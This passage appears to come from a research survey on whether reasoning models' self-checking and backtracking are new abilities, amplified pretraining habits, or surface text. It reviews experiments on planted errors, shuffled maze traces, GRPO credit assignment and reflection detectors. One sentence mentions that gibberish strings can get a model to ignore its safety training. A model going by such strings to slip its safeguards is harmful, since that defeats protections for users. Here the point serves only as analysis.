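A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when the error is its own rather than the user's. A model that recovers from 80 percent of the user's errors and 28 percent of its own would have a blind spot of 65 percent. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent without any training, which suggests that the models mostly had the ability to correct their own errors already.

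However, models catch planted errors more easily than natural ones. When Tsui tested them on mistakes that models had actually made and failed to correct, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent, even when the mistake was in the user's message. OLMo-2 also did worse on its own mistakes, making at least one correction in 154 of the 240 combinations. Those tests, though, used only problems that every saved version of a given size had got wrong. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on planted errors does not teach models to correct their own, even when the planted errors cover a broad range of plausible mistakes.

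Models can also recover from an error without visibly backtracking. According to *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), R1 models given grade-school problems with planted errors reached the right answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases while leaving the error in the trace, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6 percent. Some of the recoveries in Silver and colleagues' table may also have happened without visible correction, or the model may have memorised the answer to a well-known test problem. The planted-error experiments are therefore better evidence that models without reasoning training can get past a mistake than that they already backtrack as R1-Zero does.

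### Where the habits come from

Worked solutions by people are an obvious source of these patterns, but they contain few examples. Gandhi and colleagues had a model classify 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, and it found verification and backtracking infrequently. Yeo and colleagues did find web pages containing checks of an answer already given or several approaches to the same problem.

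Yeo and colleagues also had GPT-4o list phrases typical of an aha moment and searched for similar text in OpenWebMath, a collection often used in pretraining. Many matches came from forum threads in which several users propose approaches, object and correct each other. They suggest that long traces may have originated in human dialogue, though they note that forums make up much of OpenWebMath anyway. A base model that continues such a thread writes both the mistakes and the objections, which usually come from different users. This could help explain why Tsui's models corrected a user's error more readily than their own, although Tsui attributes the difference to the fine-tuning data, in which words like "wait" and "hold on" hardly occur.

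Text by earlier models, such as the OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's pretraining data, is another likely source of these habits. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math was pretrained on questions joined directly to their answers. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.2 percent on five benchmarks when given the bare question, but 23.8 percent when the prompt first showed four worked examples, which would normally help a model that had only learned to continue web pages. If they are right, some experiments on "base" Qwen models start from something closer to a fine-tuned model. But model-written text may not be necessary, because the Essential AI researchers were surprised to see so much explicit reflection in OLMo-2, which had learned from ordinary web data.

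Gandhi and colleagues tested the link between pretraining and later gains by continuing Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from OpenWebMath. They used two versions of the data, one rich in the four behaviours and one with little of them. A model had rewritten all the documents as questions, thoughts and answers, with instructions to keep the behaviours in the rich version. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the Llama trained on the rich version matched Qwen, while the other improved only a little. The experiment shows that pretraining text can supply the habits, but it does not show that raw web pages contain them in the same concentration.

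Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues' *Echo Chamber* (2025) controlled the pretraining data completely by training small models from scratch. The data mixed mathematical text with sets of solved problems in recognisable formats, some with solutions in code and some in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning then led a 150-million-parameter model to produce solutions in a single format within one pass through the training problems, and most of the gain in accuracy came at the same time.

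Amplification does not always favor the most common or most accurate habit. One model started with 62 percent of its answers in one code format and 28 percent in another, and it switched to the second. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the pretraining data in the first format, the model settled on the first instead, although its answers in the second were initially more accurate, and it ended up performing worse. Models with a billion parameters tended to use ordinary language. The experiment tracked formats, not checking or backtracking, but it shows how quickly rewarding correct answers can make one learned way of writing displace the others.

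### How steady growth can look sudden

Part of the appeal of the new-ability view lies in timing, such as the late spike of "wait" in R1-Zero. But a habit can grow steadily in one sense and still seem to appear out of nowhere. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of answers, its odds are p / (1 − p). Suppose that every update multiplies these odds by the same factor. The logarithm of the odds then rises by a fixed amount s per step, so after t steps

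ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + s × t

where p₀ is the share at the start. Take a habit that begins in 0.1 percent of answers, with s = 0.001, so that each update raises the odds by about a tenth of a percent.

| Step | Log-odds | Share of answers with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.91 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | −4.91 | 0.7% |
| 4,000 | −2.91 | 5% |
| 6,000 | −0.91 | 29% |
| 7,000 | 0.09 | 52% |
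| 8,000 | 1.09 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 3.09 | 96% |

Every update multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the share grows by less than 0.2 percentage points in the first thousand steps and by more than 23 between steps 6,000 and 7,000. Someone watching the graph would probably look for an event around step 5,000 to explain the faster growth.

This table is an illustration, not a fit to any training run, and its constant factor is a simplification. In GRPO, only answers that contain a behaviour contribute directly to its growth, so a rare habit would probably gain more slowly at first than the table shows, and its later rise would look even more sudden.

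A base model's habit can also be too rare to show up in a sample. A habit that occurs in 0.1 percent of answers would be absent from about three in four samples of 300 answers. Verification in Mistral-Small-24B rises from near zero to about half of all answers, and the curve would look much the same whether the base model had the habit at a low rate or lacked it.

### Is one in a thousand an ability?

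Someone who believes in new abilities can accept these findings and still object that a habit found once in a thousand samples is not an ability in any useful sense. We would not say that an editor who checks one page in a thousand can proofread. A language model assigns some probability to almost any text, including correct proofs that it would never produce in practice. If any probability above zero counts as "already present", no result could disprove the amplification view, and it explains nothing about training.

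One possible threshold is whether a habit appears often enough in the base model's answers for training to amplify it. R1-Zero generated 512 answers per training step, so a habit found in 0.1 percent of answers would turn up about every other step. A habit found in one in a million would turn up about once in 2,000 steps, and a single update would hardly make it common. A habit can meet this threshold and still be far too rare to help anyone who uses the base model.

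A low overall rate might also mean that the base model seldom reaches a point where a check is needed. Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen2.5-1.5B the beginning of a trace from its fine-tuned counterpart, cut off just before the word "wait". The base model then reflected in 18.6 percent of cases, about thirty times its usual rate. This response to the situation fits the amplification view, but the base model still didn't reflect in about four out of five places where the fine-tuned model had.

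The findings on superficial self-reflection are harder to reconcile with the amplification view. If training only made checks more frequent, the proportion that improve an answer should stay about the same. But Liu and colleagues themselves describe superficial reflection becoming effective, which implies that this proportion rises. The rise is compatible with amplification if training mainly improves the timing of checks, or if, as Yeo and colleagues suggest, it recombines skills from pretraining into new behaviours. Such a recombination, however, is close to what opponents of the amplification view mean by a new ability.

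## The case that the names only describe text

If the names only describe text, superficial self-reflection is to be expected. Base models learn from human writing in which "let me verify" comes before a calculation and "wait" before an objection. They can put such phrases in the right places without checking anything, in which case "self-verification" describes only how the passage reads.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for this view in *Position*. They urge researchers to stop calling the text before an answer a "reasoning trace", because nobody has established that it records reasoning. They prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens" and suggest that the human-sounding phrases may imitate "cultural routines" in the training data. They accept that writing these tokens makes answers more accurate. They also accept that a passage may mean what it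 appears to mean, but argue that it doesn't have to, and that where it does, the match may be an accident of the training text.

### A reward that ignores the trace

Kambhampati and colleagues' main argument is that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards right answers "with no guarantees of trace correctness", so an empty "let me verify" can get the same reward as a real check. Readers can't easily tell the difference either. R1 writes pages of text even on small problems, and the researchers suspect that people look at parts of it, recognise phrases a human solver might use and assume that the rest is sound.

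A reward for right answers indirectly favours real checks wherever there are mistakes to catch, though it doesn't guarantee them. A real check sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, which an empty check can do only by luck. The case that the names only describe text is strongest for problems that the model would have solved anyway, where real and empty checks get the same reward.

Kambhampati and colleagues also object to DeepSeek's "aha moment". They argue that a model has no internal state like the sudden change of mind that may lead a person to say "aha", because each computation differs from the last only in having one more token in the input. But before the model produces each token, it computes internal activations from everything it has written, and these could well differ depending on whether the last step was wrong. The model's design doesn't rule this out, so researchers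 have to measure whether it happens.

If traces aren't reasoning, why do they help? Kambhampati and colleagues offer an answer that they call speculative, which is that the model learns to extend its own prompt. For a task T there may be some extra text A such that

P(model solves T, given T + A) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

and training teaches the model to produce a suitable A for each task. Nothing requires A to make sense to a person. Strings of gibberish can get a model to ignore its safety training, for example, so text can evidently steer a model without meaning anything to a reader.

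### How a useless phrase can spread

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit, so RLVR can make a phrase more common even if the phrase has no effect on whether the answer is correct.

Take a group of 16 answers to one question. In eight of them the model works carefully and gets six right, and in the other eight it rushes and gets two right. The phrase "let me verify" occurs in six careful answers and two rushed ones, and has no effect: careful answers are right three times in four with or without it, and rushed answers one time in four. On average, five of the eight right answers will contain the phrase (6 × ¾ + 2 × ¼), and so will three of the eight wrong ones. The formula from Abdulsalam and colleagues then gives the total push on the phrase:

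√(8 × 8) × (5/8 − 3/8) = +2

Careful work, which produces all of the benefit, scores √(8 × 8) × (6/8 − 2/8) = +4. The useless phrase scores half as much because it tends to appear alongside careful work.

Suppose that after more training the model works carefully every time. The phrase is now as common in wrong answers as in right ones, so the bracket is zero and the reward no longer makes the phrase more or less common. Its frequency stays the same, apart from chance and the weak effect of the penalty for drift. A penalty for length would tend to remove the phrase, because useless words would lower the reward, but R1-Zero's reward included no such penalty.

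A model can also keep writing a phrase after the phrase stops helping. Early in training, the model may need to write out a check to catch its errors. If it later learns to get the calculation right the first time, it may still write the check, even though answers with the check are no more likely to be right than answers without it.

A check that still works has an advantage over both. Suppose all 16 answers are careful, half contain "let me verify", and the phrase now introduces a test that repairs every mistake. All eight answers with the phrase are right, compared with six of the eight without it, so the push is √(14 × 2) × (8/14 − 0) = +3.0. Useless phrases can therefore spread under RLVR, but working checks should spread faster on problems where the model still makes mistakes. Experiments are needed to find out how much of R1's checking is of each kind.

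### Mazes solved with another maze's trace

Testing whether the meaning of a trace matters is easier when a program can check the trace. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes of 30 by 30 squares and the standard search method A*. A* keeps a list of squares it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each one a score f = g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It repeatedly explores the square with the lowest score and adds that square's free neighbours to the list. If a corridor leads away from the goal, some square elsewhere soon has a lower score, and the search resumes from there. An A* trace therefore contains branching and backtracking that a program can verify line by line.

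Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its A* trace and a correct path. For a second model, they swapped the traces among the mazes, so each maze kept its correct path but had a well-formed trace from another maze. They trained a third model on the paths without the traces. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, using 50,000 mazes and traces in plain English. The table shows the percentage of test mazes that each model solved.

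| Model | Traces in training | Same kind of maze as in training | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Trained from scratch | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained from scratch | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Swapped | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

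Among the models trained from scratch, the one trained on swapped traces did about as well as the one trained on correct traces and far better than the one trained without traces, even though every trace it wrote was invalid. When the training mazes had randomly placed walls, the model trained on swapped traces solved 95.4 percent of the open caves, while the model trained on correct traces solved 62.1 percent. Accuracy dipped only when some of the training traces were correct and others were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces need to be consistent but don't need to be meaningful.

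Rewarding right answers did not reliably make the traces more valid. After 140 steps of GRPO, the model trained on randomly placed walls and correct traces solved 89.1 percent of mazes of that kind, up from 56.2 percent, but the share of its right answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. In the model from the upper half of the table, that share stayed near 98 percent on familiar mazes. The reward can evidently leave validity unchanged or let it fall, as Kambhampati and colleagues' argument about training implies.

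The lower half of the table is much less favourable to the surface-text view. In the pretrained model, swapped traces did worse than no traces on all three kinds of maze shown, and correct traces did better than swapped ones on all five kinds tested. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the others, because the model trained on swapped traces greatly outperformed the original Qwen3-8B, which solved 1.3 percent of the familiar mazes. But training on paths alone produced the same gain, so it can't be attributed to the swapped traces. Qwen3-8B may also have seen maze problems in pretraining, as Valmeekam and colleagues note, and may have needed to learn little more than the right answer format.

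Small models trained only on mazes may therefore be a poor guide to models such as R1. One solved just 5 of 100 trivial grids in which the start and the goal lay in open space. But some results with pretrained models fit the surface-text view. Kambhampati and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned for question answering did better with incorrect traces than with correct ones.

How much the trace matters also depends on how hard the problem is. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, who include several members of the same group, trained small models from scratch on generated word problems in school arithmetic. Models that learned from other problems' traces still got 82 percent of the answers right. They solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only 20 percent of those with fifteen. On problems with 20 to 23 operations,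 longer than any in training, they scored 16 to 17 percent, hardly more than always answering zero would get. The model trained on correct traces scored 58 to 83 percent on these. Presumably a model can work out a short problem internally whatever it writes, but needs to write down intermediate results for a long one.

Even the model trained only on correct traces wrote invalid traces for 31.6 percent of its right answers to the longest problems. More than half of these traces had no errors of form or arithmetic and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities. Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on scrambled traces. Light scrambling did not reduce accuracy, although none of the resulting traces passed the check. But a lightly scrambled trace keeps most of its original content, and heavier scrambling cut accuracy on 20-operation problems from 83.3 to 43.5 percent.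 Puduppully and colleagues call their conclusions narrower than "chain-of-thought does not matter."

### Random digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, using a larger pretrained model and ordinary mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces generated by QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training on altered versions of the traces.

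| Training traces | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All reflective words removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Removing every reflective word lowered the score by 3.3 points, about a third of the gain from training, while shuffling the steps erased the whole gain. Models trained on shuffled steps also show how easily a model can write reflective words without reflecting. Over 92 percent of their answers began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

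These results support the claim that reflective words are surface text more than they support the same claim about whole traces. If any consistent text were enough, training on steps from other problems should have helped, as training on other mazes' traces helped the small models. Instead, the model scored 12 points lower than it did without fine-tuning. However, Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems, while each swapped maze trace was coherent in itself, and that difference may matter.

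Li and colleagues corrupted the training examples, not the traces that the model wrote when they tested it, so its tolerance for wrong digits doesn't prove that the content of a trace has no effect on the answer. Qwen already knew arithmetic, so it could have learned from a corrupted example when to test a result or change approach, and then done its own sums correctly. That would also explain why Gandhi and colleagues could prime Llama with wrong solutions. When every digit was random, the model probably learned to write random digits.

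To find out whether the content of a model's working matters while the model runs, researchers have to change it during the run. Silver and colleagues did this by planting errors, which made most of the models far less accurate, so the numbers in the working clearly affected the answers.

### The view in 2026

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* gathered opinions from both sides. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute agreed that traces improve accuracy, but said that the text may not be faithful to what goes on inside the model and that much of it isn't needed. William Merrill, who co-wrote a 2024 study in which strings of dots could replace a readable trace, saw no guarantee that a trace is meaningful. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubted that reinforcement learning encourages faithful traces. Kambhampati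 compared traces to the mumbling people do to jog their memory, and proposed that models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI took the opposite view, that the company's model reasons "like a human would". He dismissed critical results from Apple as a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. All the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially those on small open models, may not apply to the newest ones. Outsiders can hardly check this because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their models' raw traces private. For the unit-distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

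Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared reflection in people and in mostly older models. They asked both to answer the same questions, then showed them their own answers and let them revise. On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, people's average accuracy rose from 83.0 to 88.0 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 81.5 percent, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 94.8 to 95.3. When the task was to guess a film rating from a review, people's errors shrank on the second attempt, while every model's grew. Tao and colleagues conclude that the models produce new answers influenced by their old ones rather than correcting the old ones, a process they call "conditioned re-generation".

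They explain this by arguing that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about an answer without outside information. That explanation is incomplete at best, because the people had no outside information either and still improved. Redoing a long calculation often exposes a mistake, even though it adds no information. The experiment also tested only the revision of finished answers. R1 normally writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, so any useful checks in that trace would already have raised its first score. On the mathematics questions, Tao and colleagues also found that models could detect their own errors to some extent, which is hard to explain if the models' reflection is only a style of writing.

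The view that the names only describe text may fit smaller models better. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) studied models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that prompting them to critique or verify their work did more harm than good. With these prompts, the models sometimes made fewer calculation errors, but they invented more facts and skipped more logical steps. It describes them as producing "text that looks like reflection". Its explanation is that the models are too small to reflect effectively, which leaves open the possibility that larger models really do reflect.

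Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, trace failures of self-correction in language models to the fact that the same system generates an answer and monitors it. Human thinking has dedicated control networks in the brain, and perception and other people constantly correct it. A checker that shares the solver's blind spots will miss many mistakes. This would make self-verification unreliable, but it would still count as checking.

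### Words that work without their usual meaning

A trace can affect the answer even if its words don't mean what a reader takes them to mean. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes this point by distinguishing reasoning tokens from reasoning text, meaning those tokens as a person understands them. A language model runs a separate computation for every token, and the tokens already written carry its state from one computation to the next. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, for example, "53" stores a result that later steps need. A model could in principle store such results in a form that no reader would recognise. Writing "wait" could also make a new approach more likely even if the model had found nothing doubtful in the old one.

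Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with placeholders and found that extra tokens alone are not always enough. Deleting a word like "wait" would show whether it affects the answer, but not whether it expresses doubt. If it does express doubt, the model should write it more often after mistakes than after correct steps, and the text that follows should deal with the step in question.

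## What each view predicts and how the behaviours are counted

When researchers ask whether a model's backtracking is "genuine" or "emergent", they are usually asking several questions at once. These include whether the base model already backtracked, whether the answer would be different without the backtracking, and whether the model backtracks because a step is wrong or doubtful or does so regardless.

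Whether a behaviour is new is a separate question from whether it is useful. Qwen already backtracked on Countdown before reinforcement learning, and when Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama to do the same, Llama gained far more from training. *Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 study, reports that the mechanism behind backtracking in one model has four parts, three of which are already in the base model: a sensor, an evaluator of whether the solution so far is correct, and a part that produces the interrupting word. Reinforcement learning adds the fourth, a gate that combines the sensor and the evaluator. When the researchers removed the internal signal that drives backtracking, models from several families backtracked about half as often but were right just as often. The remaining backtracking may still matter, though.

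A check can also be useful without being triggered by doubt. A model that rechecked every multiplication out of habit would still catch some mistakes.

The evidence on whether harder problems trigger more reflection is mixed. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label each step in the traces of four reasoning models. The share of reflective steps was highest on MATH-500, although its problems are easier than those of the AIME. *ReflCtrl* (2025) found the opposite pattern within one set of grade-school problems, where a small model's reflection rate was 37.5 percent on questions it usually got wrong and 25.8 percent on those it nearly always got right. The second comparison better isolates the effect of difficulty, because benchmarks also differ in many other ways.

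Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, looked at the points where a model states an answer and could stop. Three 32-billion-parameter models stated an answer about eight times per trace, although about 87 percent of the traces contained only one distinct answer. The researchers also asked the models at these points how confident they were, and used the replies to find a direction in the internal activations that corresponds to confidence. Pushing the activations towards confidence made a word like "wait" less likely to come next, and pushing them away from it made such a word more likely. A model may therefore recheck a right answer because its confidence is low, rather than out of blind habit or in response to an actual error.

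### Three senses of "emergent"

"Emergent" can mean that nobody rewarded the behaviour directly, that it appeared suddenly, or that the base model lacked it altogether. R1-Zero's checking is emergent in the first sense, which is the weakest, but that does not establish where the checking came from.

Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly depends heavily on how it is measured. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger language models have it and smaller ones don't, and they collected tasks on which accuracy stayed near chance up to some model size and then rose steeply. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. If only fully correct answers count, steady improvement on each token looks like a sudden new ability. For example, a model that gets each token right with probability p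 gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰, which is 0.1 percent for p = 0.5, 11 percent for p = 0.8 and 90 percent for p = 0.99.

That dispute was about model size, but the choice of measure also affects how changes during training appear. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the change looks gradual when measured by the ten-word total but sudden when measured by the count of "wait" alone.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, define an "aha moment" precisely enough to test. For a given problem, a saved version of the model (a checkpoint) qualifies if

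1. every earlier checkpoint solved the problem less often than a threshold δ₁,
2. every earlier checkpoint changed strategy in mid-trace less often than δ₂, and
3. at this checkpoint, traces with such a change are right more often than traces overall, by more than δ₃.

The first two conditions concern where a behaviour comes from and the third concerns its effect, but the third shows only a correlation. A model might change strategy mainly in traces that already contained a better analysis of the problem, and those traces would reach the correct answer more often even if the change contributed nothing.

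### Four tests

| Test | New-ability view | Amplification view | Surface-text view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many samples from the base model (large k) | The trained model stays ahead at large k; working checks are missing from the base model's samples | The base model catches up as k grows; some of its samples contain working checks | Reflective phrases turn up in the samples, but do no work; no firm prediction for pass@k |
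| Deleting or forcing checks | Deletion hurts the trained model; forcing the base model to check helps little | Deletion hurts the trained model; forcing the base model to check recovers much of the gain | Deletion changes little; forced checks help no more than other extra text |
| Planted errors | The trained model repairs kinds of error that the base model never repairs | The base model repairs some, and the trained model repairs more | Reflective words are about as common after correct steps as after errors |
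| Internal signals before and after RLVR | Training creates a signal for errors or for turning back | The base model has the signal, and training strengthens its link to behaviour | No signal of error drives the words |

No single test separates all three views. If deleting checks lowers a model's accuracy, that is evidence against the surface-text view, but it doesn't show whether the ability is new or amplified, because checks should affect the answer in either case. Large-k sampling can help show where an ability came from, but pass@k measures answers and not behaviours. A model could solve new problems because its arithmetic had improved, even if its checking had not changed.

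Internal signals also need careful interpretation. Ward, Lin and colleagues found a direction in a base model that is related to backtracking, which fits the amplification view. They tested whether it represents something like uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

The planted-error test is more informative when researchers run it before and after training and also include correct working. Kou, Hou and colleagues did this with the open model OLMo-3 in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026). They gave the model the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences.

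| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

To separate better detection from a greater readiness to write the word, they used a measure from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. A word that ignored errors would have a d′ of 0. For "wait", d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29. If the model had only become readier to write "wait", d′ would have stayed at 0.77, and a false-alarm rate of 25.4 percent would have gone with a hit rate of about 54 percent instead of 74.

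The base model's figures count against the surface-text view, because "wait" was already more than twice as common after errors. The rise in d′ fits an amplification view in which training improves timing as well as frequency, but it could also support the view that the abilities are new. OLMo-3's base model is also an imperfect baseline, because its developers had included reasoning traces in a late stage of pretraining.

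### Why detectors disagree

Results for Mistral-Small-24B show how much the measured frequency of these behaviours depends on the detection method. Zeng and colleagues used a judge and found verification and backtracking in about half of the trained model's answers to olympiad problems. Kou and colleagues counted "wait" in the same model's answers to MATH-500 and found it less than once per 100,000 tokens. The problems differ, but the gap is probably due mainly to wording. The trained model wrote phrases like "let's try another possibility", which a judge can recognise as backtracking but which a count of "wait" doesn't include.

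Counting words can also overstate how often a model reflects. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which its developers fine-tuned on reasoning traces, writes "but" 98.3 times per 1,000 tokens and "wait" 0.2 times. It would seem to reflect constantly by DeepSeek's list, because the list includes "but".

| Detector | What it registers | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Listed words, wherever they occur | Counts ordinary uses; misses checks in other words |
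| Model judge | Passages that fit a written definition | Results vary with the definition and the judge |
| Probe | Internal activations like those in labelled examples | Learns the labeller's mistakes |
| Change of answer | A new answer that replaces an earlier one | Misses checks that confirm the answer |

**Word lists.** Even with a long list, the count may depend mostly on one word. Zhu and colleagues searched R1's output for 17 terms, and "wait" accounted for 97.2 percent of the reflections they found. Other lists are very broad. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) lists the most frequent "reflection keywords" of three models, including "but" and "maybe", and treats the overlap between models as evidence of universal reflection behaviours, but it shows only that the models share a vocabulary. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) includes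 "rather than" and "option b" in its list, but calls the count "a surface measure" and uses it only to compare conditions.

Even comparing counts of reflective phrases before and after training fails if training changes how a model words its checks. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that two small Qwen2.5 models used fewer of these phrases after RLVR, whereas DeepSeek's model used more. The Qwen models may have checked their work less or used fewer words to do so.

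**Model judges.** A model judge can recognise a check in unexpected words, but it needs a definition, and definitions differ. The instructions in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) require a significant change of course and warn against counting minor arithmetic errors. A corrected sum might not count under those instructions, while "I made a mistake" always counts on the chemistry list. Judges can also misread a solution, as when GPT-4o-mini, used by Liu and colleagues, labelled one as containing self-reflection although the model that wrote it had only tried 496, seen that it was not a multiple of 3 and moved on to 492.

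Two detectors can agree on most steps even if they often disagree about which ones are reflection. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, compared three judges with a word list and found that each pair agreed on more than 85 percent of steps. In *ReflCtrl*, a word list and a judge agreed on 87.3 percent of 28,413 steps. But the judge labelled only 17.3 percent of the steps as reflection, so a detector that labelled none as reflection would have agreed with it on 82.7 percent. The word list found 59 percent of the steps that the judge labelled as reflection, and the judge rejected about a third of the steps the list flagged.

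The choice of model judge can even reverse a trend. Kou and colleagues had human experts label a small sample of 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning, without telling them which version had written each one. Weighted to represent all sentences, the experts' labels showed revisions rising from 1.3 to 15.9 percent. One model judge's labels also showed a rise, from 1.5 to 12.9 percent, but another's showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 percent.

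d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's GPT-4o judge agreed well with human labels, and it found changes of strategy in about 6 percent of traces. Before relying on its verdict, however, they required the trace to contain a cue phrase. Their detector therefore also has the word list's blind spot.

*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, compares probes with features of the text. An automated labeller found backtracking in 3 to 10 percent of trace segments, often in segments near each other. Predictors based on surface features reached an ROC-AUC of up to 0.80, which means an 80 percent chance of scoring a random backtracking segment above a random other segment. Guessing would give 0.5. Probes were better at both recognising backtracking and predicting that it would start in the next segment. At best, they caught 47 percent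 of cases while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the other segments. If 50 in 1,000 segments contain backtracking, that means about 24 correct alarms and 48 false ones.

The researchers conclude that backtracking reflects an internal state and not merely surface cues in the text. The probe's predictions support this because they come before the model writes the words. But the probe may be detecting an error, general uncertainty, or just a stretch of text in which the model habitually backtracks.

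### Thresholds, bursts and changed answers

Long and colleagues' judge labelled around a third of all steps as reflective, far more than the workshop study's 3 to 10 percent. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because "reflective" covers any comment the model makes on its own reasoning. Long and colleagues classed 40 to 58 percent of Qwen3-8B's reflective steps as rechecks, and 85 to 95 percent of those only confirmed an earlier result. Rechecks that corrected something would then make up roughly 1 to 3 percent of all steps.

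The measured rate of backtracking also depends on whether traces or segments are counted. *The Value Axis* (2026) counts a whole trace as backtracking if it contains a single phrase such as "wait" or "actually", and 1,584 of 4,550 AIME traces (35 percent) did. If 5 percent of segments contained backtracking at random, nearly every trace of 100 segments would contain some.

In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) scored backtracking instead of labelling it yes or no. They sampled 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems, and had the same model, with its reasoning mode turned off, score every line. With thresholds between 20 and 40, about 93 to 96 percent of the correct AIME 2024 traces counted as containing backtracking. With thresholds of 50 and 60, 77 to 80 percent did.

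They then grouped backtracks no more than 500 words apart into bursts. At the lower thresholds, correct AIME 2024 traces averaged about 1.8 bursts of two or more backtracks, and incorrect ones about 4.7. Incorrect traces were also much longer, so they compared traces at the same relative position. In the last twentieth of the trace, backtracks made up 4 to 5 percent of lines in correct traces and 21 to 25 percent in incorrect ones. The first backtrack usually came earlier in correct traces. Early, isolated backtracking is evidently compatible with success. Late bursts accompany failure but need not cause it, since these averages pool all the problems, and a hard problem could lead to both bursts and wrong answers.

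The scores are hard to compare across models. When Qwen3.5-9B rated its own traces, most scores were either below 10 or between 80 and 90. Raising the threshold from 10 to 30 increased the average number of bursts in its correct AIME 2024 traces from 1.6 to 4.7, presumably because the stricter threshold split long chains into several bursts. The researchers had no human labels to check the scores against.

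A change of answer can reveal backtracking even without a written trace. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a model that reasons only in internal states. It counts a backtrack when the model's preferred answer stays the same for at least three steps, then changes to another that also lasts at least three steps and becomes the final answer. This happened in 32 percent of cases. Counting words from a list would have found none of these backtracks. In Cheng and colleagues' study, by contrast, many traces repeat "wait" without any change of answer.

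### Which models researchers can study

Nearly all of these counts come from small open models, since the leading laboratories rarely release full traces. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro point out that developers also rarely release checkpoints from the middle of training, so the two researchers trained their own models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each at 10 to 20 points during training.

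OLMo-3 is an exception, because its developers released every stage. But Kou and colleagues examined only reinforcement learning runs on English mathematics with models of up to 32 billion parameters, and they list training at the scale of the leading laboratories as untested. R1-Zero is much larger, and outsiders can sample from the finished model, but the published curves of its word use during training come from DeepSeek's own researchers.

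## Can trained models solve what the base model cannot?

Researchers can test the new-ability view's prediction about large k by sampling hundreds of answers from an open model both before and after RLVR.

### Curves that cross

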